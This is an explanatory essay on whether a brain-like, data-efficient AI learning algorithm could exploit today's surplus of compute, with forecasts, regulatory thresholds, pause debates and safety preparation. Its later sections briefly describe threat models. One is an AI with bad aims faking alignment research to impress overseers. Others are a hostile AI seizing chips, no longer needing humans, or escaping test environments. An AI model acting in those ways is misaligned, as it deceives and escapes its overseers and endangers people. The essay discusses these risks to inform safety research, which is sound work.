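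Forethought expects progress to slow, but not stop, once AI learns past the human level. Developers now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by getting AI to rebuild software that people wrote. Once an AI is better than the experts, it has nobody to copy and has to create its own lessons. It can do so because checking the answer to a hard problem is often easier than finding it, but each improvement would take more work. The slowdown would be worst in fields where checking is hard too.

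### Learning chess and learning to slow ageing

How much a surplus of compute helps with a particular skill depends largely on how long the world takes to respond. The time needed to learn it is roughly

number of rounds × (time to get an answer + time to think),

where a round is a trial whose design depends on the result of the one before. Faster chips reduce the time to think. More copies can reduce the number of rounds, because they try many things at once, but some trials will always have to wait for others.

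Chess is the easy case, and AlphaZero mastered it in about four hours. If a move takes a twentieth of a second and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, one game takes four seconds. A single copy can play 3,600 games in a row in four hours, and the network can improve between games. Thousands of other copies can do the same at the same time. The rules determine the result of each game, so the only delay is computation, which more or faster chips shorten. Mathematics with a proof checker and much of programming work in the same way.

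Medicines that slow ageing are at the other extreme. According to Transformer, an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which of them work. Suppose each trial takes ten years and researchers need three in a row, because each result changes what they test next. If people take two years to plan each trial, the programme takes 36 years, and a machine that thinks instantly would shorten it to 30. With 3,800 lifetimes of compute, the machine might choose better drugs at the start and test hundreds of them at once, so perhaps two trials in a row would be enough. Those would still take 20 years and a great many volunteers.

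Its best chance of going faster would be to find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that predicts how long people will live. Researchers could then run trials in months. To know the sign was reliable, they would have to compare it with how long people lived. Old blood samples from people who have since died could provide some of that evidence straight away. But a drug unlike any that people have taken before might change the sign without changing lifespan, and only a long trial would reveal that.

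## When such an algorithm might be found, and by whom

None of these uses of compute can start until somebody finds the algorithm, and the growth of data centres is a poor guide to when that will happen. Forecasts like Cotra's estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, then look for the year in which a company could afford it. This method works if developers lack only the hardware, but in the overhang scenario they have the hardware and lack the algorithm. GPT-4's training run in 2022 used as much computation as twenty human lifetimes, on the central estimate, so the industry passed one lifetime's worth years ago without getting a human-level learner.

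Compute trends still help somewhat in estimating the date, because cheaper compute makes the search easier. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expected the price of a lifetime-sized run to fall from about $200,000 in 2025 to about $30,000 in 2030. A group with a million dollars could then try 33 ideas at full scale instead of five. The commenter thought that this, together with growing investment in AI research, might justify up to about a 25% chance of finding the algorithm within ten years, before counting any help from language models.

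Plentiful compute can also make a method work even when its inventors have set it up badly. Greenblatt thinks researchers could have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3 to reason, and got interesting results in mathematics, years before anyone did, but they would have needed to get many small settings right. More hardware therefore probably raises the chance of a discovery in any given year, though it isn't enough to predict which year.

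### Two readings of the same gap

Byrnes says nobody knows when the next paradigm will arrive. When people pressed him in 2025, he tended to answer "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He expects the work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online.

He reminds people who find five years too soon that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Developers had to build huge data centres and train a workforce in that time, and both would already be in place for the next paradigm. He tells those who find 25 years too long that 2050 is not far off and that good ideas can take decades to find. He also doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, judging by where researchers are now.

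The comparison with language models shows how fast an idea can spread once somebody has it. It is much weaker evidence about how long the idea takes to find, because the comparison starts in 2018, after the invention of the Transformer. Another commenter on Byrnes's post made the related objection that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm, so a person who expects language models to fail has no strong reason to expect a replacement within ten years.

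Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general AI will not arrive until six research problems are solved, and that progress in basic science is hard to predict. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists the six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%.

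Knoche's post originally said that Byrnes and Bouchard drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same gap. Byrnes replied that their views sounded compatible to him, and Knoche reworded the passage to say that they disagree about risk and timelines. Their probabilities do differ. If Byrnes's "probably" means 80%, spread evenly over his twenty years, that gives about a 10% chance by the end of 2032, which is a hundred times Bouchard's upper limit.

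Bouchard argues that nobody can predict when basic research will solve a problem, which is inconsistent with being 99.9% sure that it will take more than seven years. The six problems may also be less separate than they look, because a brain-like learner would probably solve most of them together. Bouchard also argued that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any field, but AIs have since settled open conjectures in mathematics, for example by finding counterexamples.

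One of Knoche's commenters took a position between them. In the commenter's view, superintelligence may not be close, because no existing prototype could reach it through scaling alone. But somebody could invent such a prototype at any time, and the industry could bring it to full scale within a year, as it did with reinforcement learning on checkable answers during 2025. Even without that breakthrough, the commenter expected language models to reach a limited kind of general AI as they grew from ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, but one that would learn deep skills too slowly to set off a quick takeoff.

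### AI systems as the finders

According to Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the AI companies intend to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. They therefore expect inefficient learners to start the takeoff and develop an efficient one during it, whereas Byrnes expects an efficient learner to start it.

Patel asks whether AIs that learn so badly can solve the problem of learning well. They may be able to, because they can already do long pieces of technical work. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that in 2022 GPT-3.5 could handle tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and that by early 2026 AI systems could handle tasks that take about 12 hours. He argues that many of an AI researcher's tasks take only a few hours. But finding a new theory of learning is a different sort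 of job, since people have worked on it for decades.

Language models might help find such an algorithm without becoming generally intelligent themselves. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, argues that even if language models are a dead end, they could write code for people exploring other paradigms, and only one of those people has to find the right one. This would speed up the discovery if researchers mostly lack time to test their ideas, but it would help much less if they lack the right idea.

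*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario forecast, describes the plan succeeding at a fictional company called OpenBrain. By June 2027, the company uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of a system called Agent-3 and another 25% for experiments. Algorithmic progress is ten times faster than normal. In September the copies design Agent-4, which is "only around 4,000x less compute-efficient than the human brain". By December the company has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

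On this route, there would at first be no surplus compute for training. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, a learner 4,000 times worse than the brain needs 4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost exactly what Colossus 2 could supply in 100 days at 30% use. Spare compute would appear only as the remaining gap closed, and by then OpenBrain would have been running hundreds of thousands of capable AIs for months.

The scenario's dates now look early. OpenBrain has a fully automated coder in March 2027, but a newer model from the same people forecasts one by 2030, according to the essay on recursive self-improvement.

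### Forethought's feedback loop

As AI improves, it does more and better research, but further improvements get harder to find. Whether automated research would speed up or fizzle out depends on which effect is stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question with the stock of chips held fixed. It estimates that the efficiency of language-model software doubles about every six months, and that this probably outpaces the growth in research effort behind it. The argument relies only on ordinary improvements, not a sudden jump in ability.

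Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation. It starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The result depends mainly on three quantities.

| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves at the start, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
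| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | about 10 |

The returns, r, are roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the research labour behind it doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the labour, and the cycle begins again. The simulation uses this rule:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

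where p is lower when researchers get in each other's way or have to wait for experiments. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. For illustration, take p as 0.5. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. With r at 3.6 it takes 22% less, and with r at 0.4 it takes 68% more.

The acceleration can't last, because r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero when software reaches its limits. At the middle values, r drops to 1 after software has improved about 46-fold, a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and each later doubling takes longer than the last. Most of the speed in the central case therefore comes from the eightfold boost at the start. Overall, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than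 ten years.

They also give a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. This figure follows from the range they chose for r. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1. Forethought has since pointed out that some algorithms work better in bigger runs, so holding compute fixed might halve r. The range would then be 0.2 to 1.8, with only 27% above 1. This is a serious possibility because the Transformer's gains depended on scale.

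The model also gives a rough date for human-level learning efficiency. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train, which is four orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime and close to the gap in *AI 2027*. Better software has recently contributed about half an order of magnitude a year. If all of that progress went into reducing training compute, closing the gap would take eight years at the recent pace, or one year at eight times that pace. The range of starting speeds gives three months to four years.

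Closing the gap in data could take longer. Forethought cites an analysis of Atari-playing programs whose data efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. A 100,000-fold improvement is about 17 doublings, which would take 14 to 25 years at that rate, or roughly two to three years at eight times the rate. Atari is a narrow basis for a forecast, but the trend suggests that sample efficiency would not be the first problem solved.

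Forethought expects that too, because of what it calls the paradigm tax. The first AIs to match human researchers will rely on millions of human-written posts about Transformers and billions of lines of code. No textbooks exist for a technique the AIs have just invented, so they may understand it less well than the methods it replaces and fall back below human level. Companies can get around this by having AIs write many examples, but that takes time and compute. A brain-like algorithm would presumably carry the highest paradigm tax, because it would have little in common with a Transformer.

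### The debate between Patel and Greenblatt

Greenblatt defended the automated route on Patel's podcast in August 2026 (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He expected AI to take over all AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median for an AI that beats every human on the job was about 2033, though he thought it would probably arrive within a year of full automation. He guessed that the first year after automation would bring four or five years' worth of progress. With little extra compute, that much progress would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic improvements.

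He expects AI companies to train their models on small research problems with measurable results, such as getting a model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. One advantage of AI research over mathematics for this training is that partial success is visible. A researcher trying to halve a training time can see when she is halfway there, while a half-finished proof may be worthless. Patel suggested having the AI build a game-playing program that improves as it plays the same game repeatedly, an exercise that bears directly on sample efficiency.

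Patel doubted that such exercises would teach an AI to come up with new ways of thinking. He had seen AIs settle specific conjectures but not invent anything like group theory, and he thought discovering scaling laws in AI was more like inventing group theory than settling a conjecture. Greenblatt answered that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes. He considers machine learning a shallow field, where progress depends on good infrastructure and a feel for which experiments will work. If the brain's algorithm is the kind of deep idea Byrnes imagines, Greenblatt's account of the field gives less reason to expect automated researchers to find it.

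Greenblatt thought large experiments would be the hardest part to automate, because a company can afford only a few tries. He mentioned GPT-4.5, a very large model that he said people at OpenAI regarded as something of a bust. This limit would matter less for an algorithm that takes little compute to train.

They also disagreed about where recent progress came from. Patel credited the industry that pays experts to record their skills, and noted a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds training exercises. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that something essential can be a small share of spending, so the spending figures don't show where the progress came from. Greenblatt's better argument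 is that AIs now do much of the work of building the exercises.

Their main disagreement was about skills that can't be tested in a data centre. Patel asked how an AI would know whether its successor could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in the Texas politics of the 1940s or run a chip factory. Greenblatt proposed training the AI on a huge variety of unfamiliar situations until it became good at learning on the spot. He said today's models can understand a large body of code in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, up from about a day for earlier models, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

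On this account, a network trained by inefficient methods would itself become an efficient learner, improving by visible steps, so nobody would have to discover a separate brain-like algorithm. Greenblatt added that AIs good only at research, chip-making and robotics could transform the world anyway, just as someone with steamships and machine guns could have transformed the eighteenth century without any talent for parliamentary politics. Patel, who had long been sceptical, came away thinking that Greenblatt had made a good case that such a speed-up was plausible.

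The forecasts cover different events, so they conflict less than the dates suggest.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2025 | Superintelligence from a new paradigm | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Bouchard, 2025 | General AI | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Learner 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain | September 2027 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI does all AI research | About 2030 or 2031 |
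| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI beats all humans on the job | About 2033 |

### Would the rise be continuous?

If AI systems find the algorithm by steady improvement, progress could be very fast without a sudden jump. Each generation would be somewhat better than the last, and each would already be using the company's chips. People inside the company would see the learner go from 10,000 times less sample-efficient than the brain to 1,000 times, then 100, with months or weeks between stages, though outsiders might see much less of this.

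Byrnes gives two replies to the idea that language-model agents will find the new paradigm. The first is that they will remain research tools, like a search engine. That comparison is less convincing now that AIs settle open conjectures, although proofs, unlike new theories of learning, can be checked mechanically. His second reply is that it hardly matters who finds the algorithm, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. He regards the world before the discovery as a lesser problem that most safety researchers are already working on.

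The second reply is stronger. Suppose Byrnes is right that 30 person-years of research or less separate an unimpressive prototype from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at 50 times human speed by September 2027, which amounts to 15 million person-years of labour a year. They would do 30 person-years of work in about a minute, then have to wait for their experiments to finish. Automated researchers would therefore make the jump sharper if the algorithm is simple, and the rise would be smooth only if the path consists of many separate improvements, as Byrnes's critics believe.

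Byrnes also doubts that a few intermediate stages would soften the change. Even if AIs of modest ability had been working around the world for five years, he expects the far stronger system that came next to outbid or overpower them. He thinks adding a third or a fifth stage wouldn't help, because at least one of the steps would still be enormous.

Who finds the algorithm affects how soon the overhang is used. A researcher who posts a toy model online may have only a few chips, and the owners of large clusters would first have to notice the model and believe it works. An AI company whose own systems found the algorithm could start a large training run the same week and keep the method secret.

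### How the surplus grows with delay

The longer the algorithm takes to arrive, the more hardware will be waiting for it. If the available compute grows by a factor g each year and the discovery comes t years later, then

compute at discovery = compute today × g^t.

Epoch AI most recently estimated that the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grows at a slightly lower 2.5-fold a year, a discovery three years from now would come when the world has about 16 times as much compute (2.5^3), and one five years from now when it has about 98 times as much. The table applies this growth to a 100-day run on the largest data centre, which today could supply 3,800 lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP, and adds a slower rate for comparison.

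| Delay | Compute at 2.5-fold growth | Lifetimes in a 100-day run | Compute at 1.5-fold growth | Lifetimes in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,800 | 1 | 3,800 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 9,500 | 1.5 | 5,700 |
| 3 years | 16 | 59,000 | 3.4 | 13,000 |
| 5 years | 98 | 370,000 | 7.6 | 29,000 |

The calculation assumes that the largest site grows as fast as the world's total compute, that its owner can use the whole site for the new method, that the method runs as well on future chips as on today's, and that a lifetime of learning still takes 10^24 FLOP. If the faster rate continued until 2050, the late end of Byrnes's range, the world would have more than three billion times as much compute as now, but electricity and money would run out long before then.

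At the 4.6-fold yearly growth rate, capacity to run AI agents would increase roughly as much in three years as it would in five years at 2.5-fold. A deliberate pause in large training runs would also add to the surplus if factories kept making chips.

Delay would add much less to the surplus on the automated route, because extra chips would go into the earlier, inefficient learners. The surplus would grow only as fast as efficiency gains exceeded growth in the companies' demand for larger models. The table, by contrast, describes a method that nobody uses until it is discovered.

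For Byrnes's version of the algorithm, extra years matter more for the number of workers than for training, because a 100-day run on the largest site could already train 190,000 of his learners. On Carlsmith's central estimate, Colossus 2 could run 1.5 million human-speed workers. The largest site could run about 23 million three years later, and nearly 150 million after five.

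## What it would mean for safety work and regulation

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Developers can work out the total before they start training. Computation has also been a fair guide to a model's ability, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. An algorithm that reached human ability with 10^24 FLOP would break the link between computation and ability that these laws depend on.

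### Which training runs the laws cover

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and requires developers above it to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

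A run of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the European rule and a hundredth of the threshold in the Californian one. The table compares the main estimates from earlier sections with both thresholds. Its costs are based on the 2025 rate that one of Byrnes's commenters gave, about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days at 30% use | Cost | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
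|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's algorithm | 2 × 10^22 | 8 | $13,000 | Below | Below |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 390 | $670,000 | Below | Below |
| Knoche's minimum | about 10^25 | 3,900 | $6.7 million | On the line | Below |
| Knoche's expectation | over 10^26 | over 39,000 | over $67 million | Above | Above |
| Prototype 1,000 times less efficient than a brain | 10^27 | 390,000 | $670 million | Above | Above |

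The European rules are somewhat flexible. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat most text-generating models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so the developer of a 10^24 FLOP learner would have lighter duties, such as documenting its training. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the systemic-risk class because of its abilities or number of users. But the EU AI Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has a product to sell.

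California's compute threshold already excludes important models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, according to figures disclosed that December by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Legislators could lower the threshold, but one of 10^22 operations would apply to training runs costing about $7,000 and would have covered AlphaStar in 2019.

The thresholds would work better once a developer began to use the overhang. Training a single learner with all 3,800 lifetimes of compute that Colossus 2 could supply in 100 days would take 38 times the Californian limit. Running copies would not count toward the thresholds, because neither law counts inference. But if the copies kept learning on the job, the 1.5 million that Colossus 2 might run would use 10^26 FLOP in about 19 hours at full capacity, and whether that counted as fine-tuning would be open to legal dispute.

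### Tens of thousands of possible developers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the method is known and developed, probably tens of thousands of people around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. The world's stock of chips in January 2026 was enough for 1.5 million sets of ten H100s, so hardware would not limit that number. He calls a set that size "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Governments might still want to know where the giant data centres are and what code runs there, but he thinks this would help only a little.

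He thinks stopping the discovery would be no easier, since he expects it to come from published work on toy models. He notes that the United States once put export restrictions on an algorithm, but they failed to stop it spreading and the courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who are trying to replace them. These researchers can agree that language models are dangerous and present their own work as the safe alternative, under headings like "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere. He accepts that campaigners have a reason to focus on language models, since for decades hardly anyone listened to warnings about an unspecified future AI. He favours modest measures, such as governments announcing that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and thinks some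 form of liability might help.

His estimate of how many developers could train such a system depends on how much compute training takes. At 10^24 FLOP the estimate largely holds, because many companies and universities could get the use of 390 H100s for 100 days. At 10^26 FLOP it is too high, because a developer would need about 39,000 H100s for the same period, and so few organizations own clusters that size that a government could contact each of them.

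### When the first version needs a large cluster

If sample efficiency improves in steps, the early versions should appear in places regulators already watch. Greenblatt expects a prototype trained on a huge cluster with perhaps 10^27 FLOP, which would be well above both legal thresholds.

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is about what Anson Ho guesses for recent software progress, an ability that first took 10^27 FLOP to train would take 10^26 after one year and 10^25 after two. A compute threshold would alert governments to the first such systems, and they would have a couple of years to put another safeguard in place.

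One option is a rule based on what a model can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a rule would cover cheaply trained models as well as expensive ones. But somebody would have to notice the model and test it, which is hard if its developer is one of ten thousand.

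### When learning from little data uses a lot of compute

Knoche reaches the opposite conclusion to Byrnes about regulation. If using less data requires more compute, more efficient algorithms are unlikely to make controls on compute irrelevant, because human-level training would stay in large data centres. The finished model might still run on a gaming card.

That combination would make theft the weak point in regulation. A government could license every training run above 10^26 FLOP and still lose control if someone copied the trained model's parameters. The thief could not train a successor, but could run as many AI workers as the available chips allowed. Rules for this case would therefore have to cover the security of trained models as strictly as their training.

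### Limits on runs, chips and research

Governments could limit the size of training runs, the supply of chips or research into algorithms. One proposed treaty, the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. By the central estimate, a human brain does that much computation in a lifetime, so a run at the cap could train one brain-level learner. By Byrnes's lower estimate, it could train fifty.

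Forethought examines the treaty for a different weakness. The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so in four years a run at the cap would match what takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP now. Because that is near the size of today's frontier runs, they also want to restrict research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought thinks the threefold figure is too high under a cap, because many past gains appeared only as runs grew. If compute needs instead halve every 13 months, its rough figure for progress at a fixed small scale, the gain over four years is 13-fold. The cap would then stay effective much longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

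This reasoning is based on language models, so it is little reassurance about an algorithm that already works well at 10^22 FLOP. A cap on large training runs would not restrict such an algorithm.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has proposed nearly the reverse, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Forethought reports that the largest training runs would still grow under this plan, from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. It doubts that anyone could hold back algorithmic progress while runs grow this much, because bigger runs make a good method easier to spot even when its first users implement it badly.

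The plan has a further problem if a brain-level algorithm exists. A run of 10^32 FLOP uses as much compute as 100 million human lifetimes, so anyone who found the algorithm in 2035 would have an overhang about a million times larger than a 10^26 FLOP run offers today. Slowing research while building hardware comes close to creating the conditions for this scenario.

Of the three options, only limits on chips would shrink the surplus. They would come too late to prevent the first training run, which would need little compute, because the chips for it already exist. But they would reduce how many copies the discoverer could run and how far it could train a model beyond one human lifetime of experience. They would also slow ordinary AI products, which makes them the most expensive option if no one ever finds the algorithm.

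### Whether a pause stores up a larger jump

People often use the word "overhang" to argue against pausing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff because less of a compute overhang would have built up. If governments banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP for three years while the world's chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, developers could go straight to runs about 16 times larger when the ban ended. They would then miss the chance to learn from the faults of the models in between.

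The usual reply is that without the ban, developers would have done a run at least as large in the same year or sooner, leaving safety researchers less time. The disagreement is then about whether those researchers learn more from three extra years with present models or from three years in which new models keep appearing. A firm ban would probably also reduce chip orders, though companies would still buy chips to serve customers.

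Supporters of a pause add that it would have failed if it ended before anybody knew how to build the systems safely. That is a fair definition of failure, but it does not make governments any more likely to keep the pause in place. Critics say that enforcement would need an oppressive system of control. Supporters answer that countries control nuclear material without one, and that large data centres are no harder to find. That argument holds if training takes 100,000 chips, but not if it takes ten, which would be much easier to hide.

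All this concerns methods that developers already have, whereas a surplus of compute for an undiscovered algorithm builds up with or without a pause. Halting large training runs would not stop the small experiments in which Byrnes expects the discovery, and might free some chips and researchers for them. Halting research as well would postpone the discovery, but the hardware available to run the new algorithm would keep growing unless the halt extended to chip factories.

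The effect of the delay also depends on whether research continues. Ten years of continued research would leave better algorithms as well as more chips, so the first human-level system would need less compute than if research had stopped and only the number of chips had grown.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads the company, called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress on safety was too slow.

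EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay applies to pretraining but not to all the company's research, so smaller-scale work continues. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects including alignment.

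By the AI Futures Project's median estimate, 42 days without pretraining delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Presumably the researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime, and the January run will include them.

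Another of Anthropic's measures has a larger effect in the same model. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Applied to every improvement from January 2027, that would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which requires an agreement with China. He also thinks companies should pause research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

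Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post quoting the announcement, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose the company if such a public statement were a sham. The transfer of staff is better evidence of good faith, since it is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule was.

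Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to reveal much about the overhang argument, since the world's stock of chips grows by only about 11% in that time at the 2.5-fold yearly rate. The delay is more informative about what a company halts when it slows down. Anthropic postponed a giant run and continued with small experiments. That makes sense if the danger comes from scaling up the present paradigm, but it is backwards if the danger comes from a new algorithm that somebody tries out on ten chips.

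### Testing when there is little time

Developers now learn about a model partly by testing it, releasing it to a limited group and fixing what goes wrong, and they apply those lessons to the next model. This works because each generation resembles the one before it and arrives months later. If a new method went from irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less, and nobody deployed the versions in between, there might be no earlier generation to learn from.

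Testing before release would also become less reliable, because a brain-like learner would keep learning after the test. Byrnes points out that it might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. For example, a learner that could not break into a computer network when tested might manage it after reading about networks for a week. Testers would have to estimate how fast it could acquire a dangerous skill, and no standard test does that well.

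Many safety researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves. Byrnes repeats an old objection, that an AI with bad aims has no reason to solve alignment properly and will at best try to impress its overseers, and people are often impressed by wrong ideas. He also raises a new one. By the time a brain-like AI could contribute to alignment research, he expects it to find inventing superintelligence much easier, because that would take only a little more experimenting, while alignment would take hard conceptual work on problems nobody has met yet. There might be almost no period in which AI could help with alignment before it could build superintelligence.

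This argument is weaker if language models can do the work before the discovery, as their results in mathematics suggest they might. Alignment research is harder to check than a proof, so they may help less with it. Still, help from systems that existed before the discovery would not depend on how long the interval lasted.

Paul Christiano hopes that well-behaved AIs will arrive first and use up the opportunities a hostile one might exploit, such as poorly secured chips and profitable trades that nobody has made. Byrnes replies that a far more capable system would find opportunities its predecessors could not see. The surplus of chips may also remove a restraint on a hostile AI, which would have a reason not to kill people if it needed them to run power stations and chip factories. Byrnes thinks it could manage without them after very little preparation, especially if enough chips already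 existed to run hundreds of millions of copies.

### Secrecy and spending a lead

A developer that found the algorithm would have to decide whom to tell. Secrecy would keep outside researchers from studying or evaluating the method and the public from preparing for it, but once the method got out, thousands of groups could use it. Byrnes thinks either choice would defeat most plans to use AI to make AI safer, because publicity would leave no time to carry them out and secrecy would rule out public risk assessments and most outside research. He thinks banning secret AI development wouldn't solve this, because a small group with a few chips could ignore the ban and the first AI to seize more chips would gain a growing advantage.

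The remaining option is for one group to use its lead for testing, which Byrnes thinks would allow a few months at best. Current leads are not much longer. Amodei says the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year, which is why he called six weeks "very substantial".

An overhang would at least let the leading developer run many training experiments at once. If one lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, the owner of Colossus 2 could train 3,800 separate learners in 100 days. It could give them different rewards and experiences, keep them in sealed test environments, and stop some at the level of a child to see what goals they had developed. No developer today can train thousands of frontier models to compare them. The results would be less informative about a learner with far more than one lifetime of experience,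 but the experiments would still be much better than a single attempt.

If sample efficiency improved in steps, the leader would need less of this, since the weaker versions would have revealed some of the problems. If the new method needed a lot of compute, the leader's position would be more secure, because a rival who stole the idea would still need the data centre.

### What to prepare for now

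Byrnes concludes that people should work out how to align a brain-like AI, and how to test one in isolation, while that kind of AI still looks irrelevant. Waiting until it seems important could leave almost no time. He thinks this work, which is his own line of research, can start now because the brain is available to study. Even if superintelligence were 25 years away, he argues, it would deserve urgent planning, as retirement and climate change do.

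Most safety researchers work on present models instead, for good reasons. They can run an experiment on a language model and find out that they were wrong, while a theory about an algorithm nobody has written is hard to correct. Companies already use these models in their own research, so a failure could do harm without any new paradigm. If Greenblatt is right that developers will first combine a new method with language models, much of what researchers learn about today's systems will carry over. And if AI systems find the algorithm, whether they report it honestly will depend on their alignment.

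Byrnes supports contingency planning for superintelligence from language models and doesn't ask everyone to switch to his scenario. His main complaint is that, by his estimate, more than 95% of the field assumes superintelligence will come from language models. If people in the field gave his scenario even a 10% chance, they would probably want more than the remaining few percent working on it. Locking down trained models, building test environments that a clever system can't escape, and agreeing in advance who has the authority to stop a training run would be useful whichever kind of AI arrives first, and this work can start before anyone finds the algorithm.
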